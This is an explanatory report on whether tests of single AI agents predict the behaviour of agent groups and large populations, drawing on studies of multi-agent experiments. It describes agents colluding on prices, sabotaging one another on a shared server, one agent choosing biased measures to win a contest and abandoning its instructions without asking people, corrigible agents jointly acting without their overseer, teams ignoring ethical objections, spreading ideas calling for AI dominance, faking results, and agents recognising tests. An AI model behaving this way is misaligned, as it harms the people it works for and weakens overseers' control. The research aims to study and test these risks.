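Anthropic's August 2026 study gives examples of how alike agents can be. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their own branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each member of a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

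A duplicated title harmed nobody, but the same tendency was more damaging when agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Such frequent requests might work well for an agent that has the system to itself, so a test of one agent could even reward them. A limit on requests per agent would probably have prevented the problem, whatever model the agents ran on.

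The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all betray each other. They could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

In another game, between three and eight agents sold goods for which they all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

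Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too. Competing shops also match prices, so matching is weak evidence of collusion unless the price also stays well above cost. But the result suggests that a marketplace can't rely on banning private messages to prevent cartels. None of the agents had to disobey an instruction for this to happen.

### Deciding whom to believe

In an experiment on deception, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripted, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route decisions fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85.

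This test needs only one AI agent, because a script plays the others. A developer can therefore check for some group problems without assembling a group, which gives some support to relying on single-agent tests.

The next experiment is harder to replace with a script. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these showed that the other option was better. To choose correctly, the agents had to mention their own facts and take one another's seriously.

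Anthropic ran this test 400 times for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Those groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because they agreed too quickly on what the shared facts suggested.

This is a very clear failure of composition, because the only change was how the facts were divided among the agents. A tester who gave all the facts to one agent would find every model nearly perfect, and could not tell which of them make poor decisions in groups. Greater scepticism would help an agent deal with the lying scout, but it could make the group problem worse, because an agent must sometimes believe a lone dissenter.

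### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model access to a shared server that ran a Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, without mentioning the others, and let them work for four hours. An agent working alone could have got on with the task, but in these groups, agents built on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

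The researchers ran 120 of these conflicts for each model and sorted them into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, the agents reached a truce, or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled.

The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, not how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. Even if the agents apologize afterwards, a conflict that takes a company's server down for an hour could still harm the company.

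A truce may not give the owners what they wanted, either. In many successful runs the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene, which seems right. In several runs with Mythos 5, though, they held a contest to find the best-performing version of the program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions without asking the people who had given them.

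### What a group can do that one agent cannot

Developers also test whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as find security flaws. For these tests, composition would mean that if each agent in a group is below some level of skill, the group is too.

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and genuine. Agents built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and agents built on Opus 4.8 found 41. Mythos Preview agents that worked independently, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

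The difference is much smaller than it looks, because the 45 coordinated agents used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the 266 flaws were also in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic judges that, within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws were on both lists, and the coordinated agents missed nine that the independent agents found. Coordination changed which flaws the agents found more than how many tokens they used per flaw, partly because the coordinated agents built their own tools and specialised.

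Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack. Many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

More agents don't guarantee better work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive, but the structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but both merged few of them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of theirs, largely because each agent avoided the others' files. Only the Sonnet 5 group shared files and still merged most changes.

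### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why an agent that is unsure what people want might be corrigible. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain the person $10 or lose them $6. Acting is worth $2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting is worth $5 on average, because the person will allow the action only if it would gain them money.

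Real people sometimes decide wrongly, which makes waiting less attractive. If the agent's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*

An agent therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person is reliable.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extended the game to two agents in some special cases. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask more generally whether agents that would each wait when alone also wait when together. In their example, two agents each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns, and a human manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit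 is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, and their combined value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives the value each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

| First agent | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
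| Launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first does better by waiting (0.49 against 0.48). If the second agent waits, the first does slightly better by launching, and the second then does better by launching too. Once both have launched, neither can gain by changing its own choice (a Nash equilibrium), and neither has asked the manager. Each agent launches to avoid the risk that the manager would otherwise run only the other campaign.

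An agent's decision depends on its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. If the second agent launches, the first agent's launch changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It launches because the expected change exceeds the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16. The expected change is smaller than it would be if the agent launched alone, but the agent is much more certain of making a difference.

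Corrigible agents do make a corrigible group, however many there are, when the values of their actions add up, because each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the others do. The firm could therefore try to solve its problem by giving each campaign a separate budget. But even a small interaction between the campaigns can break this result. An agent that expects its campaign to be worth 0.4 will wait, but if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it launches.

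An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues contains a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each country gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and waiting is the better choice for a system that thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to act. A believable promise to wait could therefore keep both systems from acting. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why the commitment devices in the governance proposals might matter for safety as well as trade.

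The main results cover two agents and one overseer. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs. They also maximise expected value, which language models do only roughly, if at all. The proof shows that corrigible agents can resist correction together, but it does not show that deployed agents often will. A more reliable overseer would also help. If *β* fell from 1 to 0.4, each advertising agent would prefer to wait even if the other launched.

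### Teams that ignore an objection

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single language-model agents with teams built on the same model, using the same twelve tasks. In ten of them, based on cases in which American agencies penalised companies, a consultancy of agents that email one another advises a client. In the other two, a software team builds a system, one to recommend news and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

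One client is a bank that wants higher profits from loans and has noticed that poorer customers pay more in fees. A single agent refused to target vulnerable people and suggested fairer loans. A team proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan against regulators. Another language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, judged against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The single agent scored 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 for ethics, while the team scored 5.5 and 2.5.

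Across the tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. The table shows the difference between a team's ethics score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But about 78% of the gap for Opus 4.1 remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

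Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the work was divided. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents objected by email, the others ignored their messages and then stopped writing to them. In one news recommendation run, an agent wrote a document promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation first. Of the 50 articles the system recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent.

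The news example looks like an ordinary bug, and a test of the finished system would have caught it. The reviewing agents mostly ran existing tests and approved the result. Shen and colleagues report that more review alone did not close the gap, and that team structure made little difference across the 90 versions of the consultancy they sampled.

The choice of model mattered much more. Opus 4.5 almost removed the gap in two of three settings. This is strong evidence that improving a single agent can also improve the group. The OpenAI models showed no general gap. Single agents built on GPT-4.1 already scored badly on ethics, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails properly. The finding therefore applies only to some Claude models in some kinds of work. Still, the researchers had to test teams again to learn that the gap remained in news recommendations.

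### Groups that are safer than one agent

A group can also be safer than its members. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searched automatically for such groups by varying the scaffold, the software that connects several copies of a model and passes text between them. The search started from seven designs, including one in which a single agent reasons step by step and one in which several copies debate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly altered and combined the best designs, while the older GPT-4o mini did the tasks.

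The safety test used harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. The single agent responded safely to 29.2% of them and the debating copies to 36.4%. When Rosser and Foerster selected for both safety and ability, the best designs from three searches scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%. Their average score was 79.4% higher than that of the safest starting design, which scored 40.8%.

Some of the highest safety scores were misleading. One design reached 95.2% partly by refusing to answer anything outside its subject, and it did badly on a separate test of helpfulness. The researchers excluded designs that raised their scores this way. Greater safety also came with worse performance in at least one search, where the design that scored 86.0% for safety got 62.0 on a reading test, compared with 78.0 for the best starting design.

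They also searched for designs that were capable but unsafe. The worst design gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the single agent, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that grouping made the model less safe. The measure also seems unstable. On the same questions, a design that assigns roles to the agents was the least safe of the seven starting designs in the first set of runs and the safest in the second.

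Even so, a gain from 29.2% to over 80% is hard to dismiss as noise, and it means that the design of a group can add safety that its members lack. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares six models used directly and through three scaffolds, also treats the scaffold as something that can itself affect safety. However, the safer groups in *AgentBreeder* had a designer who controlled every member, and nobody has that control in an open market.

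### Groups made of copies

Almost all the groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic used only Claude models, Shen and colleagues built each team on a single model, and *AgentBreeder* used GPT-4o mini throughout. The results apply most directly to a company whose agents all run on one model, and much less to a market with agents from several developers.

It is unclear whether mixed groups would do better. Agents built on different models should make fewer identical mistakes, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will also have different instructions and histories. But copies of one model may understand one another more easily, so mixed groups might reach fewer truces and also form fewer cartels. An experiment that uses only copies cannot separate these effects.

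Researchers could test this in a reasonable number of agent-hours. Five models can form 35 different groups of three, of which only five consist of three copies of the same model. Running the shared-server conflict 120 times for each of the other 30 groups would take 43,200 agent-hours, about a third of the number needed to show that a market of 100 agents fails in less than 1% of runs.

### What each view gains

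Newer models did better in many of these experiments, often by a wide margin, which gives some support to the view that safe single agents make a safe group. But to see this improvement when testing a single agent, a developer would need to give it scripted companions like the lying scout, and someone has to think of the right script.

Many of the failures appeared within a few hours in groups of three or four agents, which is encouraging for people who want to test first. The job queue and the advertising campaigns support the governance view, because a simple rule or a separate budget might prevent the problem without any change to the agents.

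A developer can run several of these tests on its own model before releasing it, which is the most useful point for people who want deployment to wait. A regulator could require the price game, divided facts and conflicting orders tests now, and the developer could finish them within days.

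## Whether small tests predict large populations

A developer can finish those tests within days because each involves only three to eight agents, but a marketplace may have thousands. If a larger group only does more of the same thing, the developer can multiply the test results. For example, if each agent wastes a dollar a day, a thousand agents waste a thousand dollars a day. But a larger group can also behave in ways that a small one doesn't, and multiplying won't predict those.

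The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, so a large group can contain pairs that a small test would miss. If one pair in 10,000 would collude, a test with six agents would almost certainly miss it, while a market of 1,000 would contain about 50 such pairs. Large groups can also have networks that small groups can't. In a group of six, no agent has more than five contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which most had three to five contacts but the best-connected had 155. Some behaviour also dies out below a threshold but can reach most of the group above it.

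### A spread that dies out in the test

Suppose an agent finds a way to fake its results and mentions it in messages to other agents. In the test, each affected agent contacts three others, and each of those takes up the trick with probability 0.2. One affected agent therefore passes it to *R* = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 others on average. Those pass it to 0.36 more, and so on. Counting the first agent, the average total is

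1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

In about half the runs the trick reaches no other agent at all, so a tester could easily dismiss it as a minor problem.

In deployment, each affected agent contacts ten others. *R* is now 2, and the number of newly affected agents roughly doubles at each step until most of the agents they contact already know the trick. Let *z* be the share of a population of *n* agents that ends up affected. A given agent takes up the trick from any one affected agent with probability *R*/*n*, so it escapes all *zn* of them with probability (1 − *R*/*n*)^(*zn*). For large *n* this is close to e^(−*Rz*). The share that escapes is also 1 − *z*, and so

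*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

When *R* is 2, *z* is about 0.8, or about 8,000 agents in a population of 10,000. There is about a 16% chance that the trick dies out early because the first few agents convince no others.

| Contacts per agent | *R* | Chance that one case takes hold | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | None | 2.5 on average |
| 4 | 0.8 | None | 5 on average |
| 6 | 1.2 | 37% | 31% of the population, if it takes hold |
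| 10 | 2.0 | 84% | 80% of the population, if it takes hold |

The threshold is five contacts, where *R* is 1. A tester who drew a straight line through the first two rows would expect about 20 affected agents at ten contacts.

The formula assumes a large, well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to contact any other. It also assumes that each affected agent makes its contacts once, that the contacts act independently, and that the probability stays at 0.2 regardless of how many contacts an agent has or how often the trick has been passed on. Real agents often message the same few others, so many of their messages would reach agents that already know the trick, and it would probably spread less far than the formula predicts.

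If the assumptions hold, a small test can predict spread in a large population. The tester needs the probability that one contact passes the trick on and an estimate of how many contacts each agent will have in deployment. A thousand recorded contacts would estimate a probability of 0.2 to within about 2.5 percentage points. With ten contacts per agent, *R* would then lie between 1.75 and 2.25, well above the threshold.

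This reasoning comes from the study of epidemics, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes language-model agents in epidemic terms. Whether the reasoning works for these agents depends largely on whether the probability stays the same.

### When an idea passes through several agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They produced these ideas by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a set of prompts and keeping the ones that spread best. Some were fairly harmless, such as a deep concern for whales, and others called for AI systems to dominate people.

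In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them, which could only send messages, started with the idea in its instructions. The researchers counted another agent as affected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 took up the call for AI dominance, while those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not.

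Far fewer agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest. A tester who measured only the first step would therefore have overestimated how widely the idea would spread.

The researchers measured this directly in the second setting. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in files. Agents that had taken up the idea then met new ones, for up to ten steps. Each step had the same number of meetings, so the share of newly affected agents estimated the probability *p* for that step. The researchers reason that an idea will tend to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/*p* others. For a *p* of 0.2, that threshold is five contacts, the same as before.

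Ideas bred in the coding team did poorly in these chains. Those bred for chains could last many steps, partly because they included orders to copy the text word for word. Other ideas changed as they spread. One message about American dominance had become, several agents later, one about depending on Linux servers. A tester would need to keep checking an idea's content over several steps, since an idea can keep spreading after it stops being harmful.

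A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost totally immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but currently limited. That seems fair for small teams, but a low probability is less reassuring in large populations. If a warning cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.02, the threshold would rise from five contacts to 50, and an agent on a public message board could easily have more than 50. The two settings were a team of six and a chain of pairs, so neither tested the 1/*p* rule in a large population.

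The spread may also be hard to see. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which biases spread between agents through subliminal prompting. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that one agent can shift another's leanings this way without either agent noticing. A tester who searched the messages for the biased idea would then underestimate *p*, so they would have to measure how the receiving agents behave afterwards.

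### Predicting 1,000 agents from one

Baumann and Starnini ran the most direct test so far of whether measurements on a single agent predict how a large, live population behaves. Each of their 1,000 agents learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. The agents all ran on a small open model from Mistral and had no memory of earlier decisions.

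First the researchers questioned one agent at a time. They told it that *m* of its *k* contacts had shared the post, asked for a yes or no, and repeated this 200 times for each combination. They covered 147 values of *k*, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is the share of yes answers, and the population asks an agent again each time another contact shares, the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

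*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

If an agent says yes 10% of the time after one contact has shared and 30% of the time after two have, the probability that it has shared after both contacts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. The researchers put these values into a mean-field theory, which replaces individual encounters with averages over the network.

The predictions closely matched the live populations, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. They also reproduced the tipping point, which is the percentage of agents that must start sharing a post before at least half the population joins in. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the tipping point ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post.

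The same method failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts an agent had. When a fifth of an agent's contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time if it had ten contacts, but between 20% and 94% of the time if it had 100. When the researchers averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, the theory predicted that a post would spread widely from almost no initial sharers in networks with hubs. Measuring the response in one large group and applying it to every agent usually gave predictions that were at least as bad.

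So it would be risky to measure the 0.2 in the spreading example with three contacts and assume it holds for ten. The tester can check this without a bigger group by describing ten contacts to a single agent and seeing what it does. They would have to repeat the check for different content, because when one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent passed it on 82% of the time if it was about gun rights and at most 23% of the time for the other posts.

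Baumann and Starnini point out that their agents made success likely. The agents saw only the post and the count, so the measurement covered everything that could affect their answers. An agent whose answers also depend on past dealings, or on who sent a message, would need many more measurements. Baumann and Starnini also leave open whether anyone can extrapolate to numbers of contacts they haven't measured, as a tester would want to do for a network that is still growing.

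### Agreement in groups of 2 to 10,000

Other experiments use the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a word and score points if they pick the same one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a record of only its own last five rounds and no information that it belonged to a group.

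Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter out of ten, and groups of 200 did so at a similar speed, measured in rounds per agent. The small groups were therefore a good guide to whether agents in the larger groups would agree.

It was harder to predict which letter the agents would choose. When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, they picked M 50.8% of the time in the first round, which is indistinguishable from chance. A tester who asked single agents for their preference would therefore have found none. By the third round, the agents picked M at least 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. Each later meeting added to the imbalance.

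Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of five rounds, then ran the simulations from these records, which takes far less computation than querying the model each time. For one pair of words, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word but groups of six or more favoured the other, so a test with five agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

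Luck also affected larger groups less. In one case with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63% of the runs in the smallest groups shown and all of them in the largest. Above a certain size, every group that could agree chose the same word, and a theory for infinitely large populations predicted the result. The theory also accounted for two word pairs on which large Llama groups never agreed. The size at which luck stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

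A very large population may therefore be easier to predict than a medium-sized one, which would help testers. But the groups of 10,000 used stored responses instead of live agents. Flint and colleagues compared the two and found close agreement, so the shortcut is probably reasonable for a game with two words and a short memory. It would be hard to extend to an agent that reads email and negotiates contracts, because nobody could list every possible memory of such an agent.

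### Group sizes at which agents stop agreeing

In another experiment, larger groups could not agree at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent a list of every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose between two options, neither of them better than the other. If *m* is the average opinion, from −1 (all for the second option) to 1 (all for the first), most models chose the first option with a probability close to

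*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

The parameter *β* measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent picks at random when *β* is zero and always joins the larger side when *β* is very high. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of *N* agents reaches full agreement quickly only if *β* is above roughly (ln *N*)/2, which is about 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *β* fell as the list of opinions grew longer, so above some group size it was below the threshold.

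| Model | Largest group that readily agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 |

Past this size, the time a group needs to agree grows exponentially. A tester who ran Llama 3 in groups of 10 and 20 would have seen quick agreement and had no reason to expect trouble at 50. The tester could have foreseen the trouble by also measuring *β*, because testing one agent with a long list of invented opinions is enough to show that *β* is falling.

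Researchers disagree about why it falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the result and attributes it to the way models perceive long lists. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models, or between list lengths, on simple counting tasks, and they attribute the effect to the social setting and the prompt. The cause matters to testers because, if it is the list, a software update that shows agents a tally of opinions might suddenly remove the limit.

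The limit also rises with the model's capability. De Marzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating the limit to benchmark scores, but left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they never found its limit. All these models are now old. If a thousand selling agents can't settle on a common price today, a market's operator shouldn't assume that will still be true after the next model upgrade.

### How few agents can change a group's mind

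Flint Ashery and colleagues also let groups agree on one of two words and then added agents that always used the other. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of a group had to be committed to the other word before the rest switched to it. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word the group had started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups gave up the weaker word with no committed agents.

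With a range that wide, a tester has no general figure to apply to a new model. Even the 2% is hard to scale up, because it comes from groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent. The same share of 10,000 agents would be 200, but the experiment can't show whether 200 would be needed or far fewer.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that, in the naming game, it usually takes fewer committed agents to overturn a convention when agents meet only their neighbours than when any agent can meet any other. It takes the fewest when the committed agents are placed at the network's hubs. In small test groups, all the agents can usually meet each other, so these tests will tend to make a population look more robust than it is.

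*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) is partly compatible with this result, despite its title. In simulations with 10,000 agents, a standard measure of how well-connected a network is did not explain what the agents ended up believing, and populations built on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. The naming-game study found that the network affected how fast agents agreed and how easily others could sway them, but it affected which convention won in only a few cases. A tester might therefore predict the likely outcome without a map of the network, but would need one to estimate how many hostile agents could change that outcome.

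### Predicting the mix of outcomes

Testers may be able to predict only how often something happens, not what a particular group will do. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona and a set of friendly and unfriendly contacts. The researchers fitted a formula from the physics of magnets, in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and the pull of its contacts.

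The researchers scored the predictions so that always guessing that an agent would keep its opinion would earn 50%. On questions not used to fit the formula, it scored between 75% and 86% for the next round, depending on the model, and between 61% and 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions. For GPT-4o mini, it also worked on three kinds of network left out of the fitting.

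The formula was better at predicting the mix of outcomes, such as how many groups kept their first majority and how many overturned it. Its predicted shares were off by only three to five percentage points on average. Individual groups were harder to predict, and no formula could have predicted them all correctly, because identical groups often ended differently when the researchers ran them again.

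El and colleagues also tested groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the formula scored about 80% at predicting the next round. This is encouraging because the models are recent and the groups are mixed. But the researchers apparently refitted the formula to the larger groups, so the result doesn't show that measurements on 32 agents predict how 64 will behave.

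*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations of single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three families. It derives a model that predicts a team's performance on a shared task from how the team coordinates, how capable its agents are and what the task is like. Coordination that doesn't suit the task makes performance worse, so a tester can't assume that a structure that worked on one task will work on another. Like the studies of failed agent teams, it measures success at the task, not harm to others.

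*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in software teams also changed direction, falling as teams grew to about eight agents and then rising. A company that tested teams of two, four and eight would see token use per agent fall each time and might expect it to be even lower in a team of 50. Adding agents also didn't solve the problems of Anthropic's game-building groups, which had up to 80 members.

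None of these experiments predicts the failures that worry people most, such as price cartels or sabotage, in a population much larger than the one tested. The successful predictions involve agents with little or no memory making simple choices, such as whether to share or which word to use. These results show that prediction is possible in principle, and testers can use them to decide what to measure, but a market of agents that haggle and remember each other is much harder to predict.

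### Warning signs

An operator who can't predict where a threshold lies might still notice that one is near. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for early-warning signals of tipping points for years. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, and their fluctuations grow. An operator could disturb a population of agents slightly, for example by adding a few with an odd opinion, and measure how long the effect lasts.

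Early warning signals have a mixed record elsewhere. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failure in honey bee colonies. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting parts, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that when one system pushes another past its tipping point, the warning for the second may come only while the first is tipping. If a cartel spread from one online market to the next, the second market's operator might have very little warning.

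For language-model agents, there is so far little more than theory. El and colleagues varied the randomness of opinions in their fitted formula and found that the group's average opinion fluctuated most at the point where order breaks down. They calculated this from the formula, and no one seems to have shown that such fluctuations give useful warning in a live population.

In the spreading example, an operator can use a simpler measure, the average number of agents affected per case. Below the threshold, this average is 1/(1 − *R*), so the operator can calculate *R* from it. The average doubles from 2.5 to 5 when agents go from three contacts to four, and a hundred recorded cases would be enough to notice the difference. An operator who raises the number of contacts slowly can see outbreaks growing before agents reach a fifth contact, which is a good reason to expand a market in small steps.

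If conditions change all at once, a population can pass the threshold without larger outbreaks beforehand to give warning. An update that lets agents message ten others instead of three would have this effect, and a new model that is easier to persuade could too. Reversing the update might not undo the damage. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a belief that had become established in a population was harder to dislodge than it would have been to prevent.

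## Whether sandbox results hold in the real world

Baumann and Starnini checked their predictions against 1,000 live agents, but those agents were part of a simulation too. A marketplace operator needs to know whether a sandbox result will hold with real customers, real money and some dishonest sellers.

### How a sandbox differs from real use

Six differences matter most, and each can bias a result in either direction.

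| Difference | How it could make agents look too safe | How it could make them look too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of agents | The test leaves out unfamiliar agents that exploit others | Copies of one model make the same mistakes together |
| Stakes | Nobody works hard at cheating when there is no money to win | Owners with real money at risk would supervise more closely |
| Length of run | The run ends before slow problems appear | The run ends before anyone corrects early mistakes |
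| Human behaviour | Simulated users give clearer instructions than real people | Real people would notice a problem and step in |
| Hostile outsiders | The test has none | Testers put one in every run |
| Recognising the test | Agents behave well because they suspect that someone is watching | Agents cut corners to score well, or treat the harm as pretend |

A test is harder to hide from a group of agents than from a single agent. If each of 100 agents has an independent 2% chance of working out that it is in a test, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, and it can tell the others. A tester can search the agents' messages for remarks about being tested, but this won't reveal an agent that suspects a test and doesn't mention it.

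### Simulated users and simulated shops

The most controlled environments use language models to simulate everything, including the people. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used 132 scenarios in which a user, such as a patient who wants a controlled drug, talks to an agent. GPT-4o played the user, made up the results of the agent's tools and graded the outcome. The agents showed safety risks in 62% of more than 8,000 short simulations. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so this rate doesn't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

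They also read 100 of the simulations to judge their realism, and found the user believable in 92% and the tools free of critical errors in 94%. Those rates are good enough for one agent and one user, but a simulated market needs many users. If ten simulated people each have an independent 92% chance of being believable, all ten will be believable in only 43% of runs.

Microsoft's simulated market does have many users. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had agents shop for invented customers, who wanted particular dishes from a restaurant with, say, live music. Other agents represented the restaurants. The larger of two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

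gain = value × fit − price

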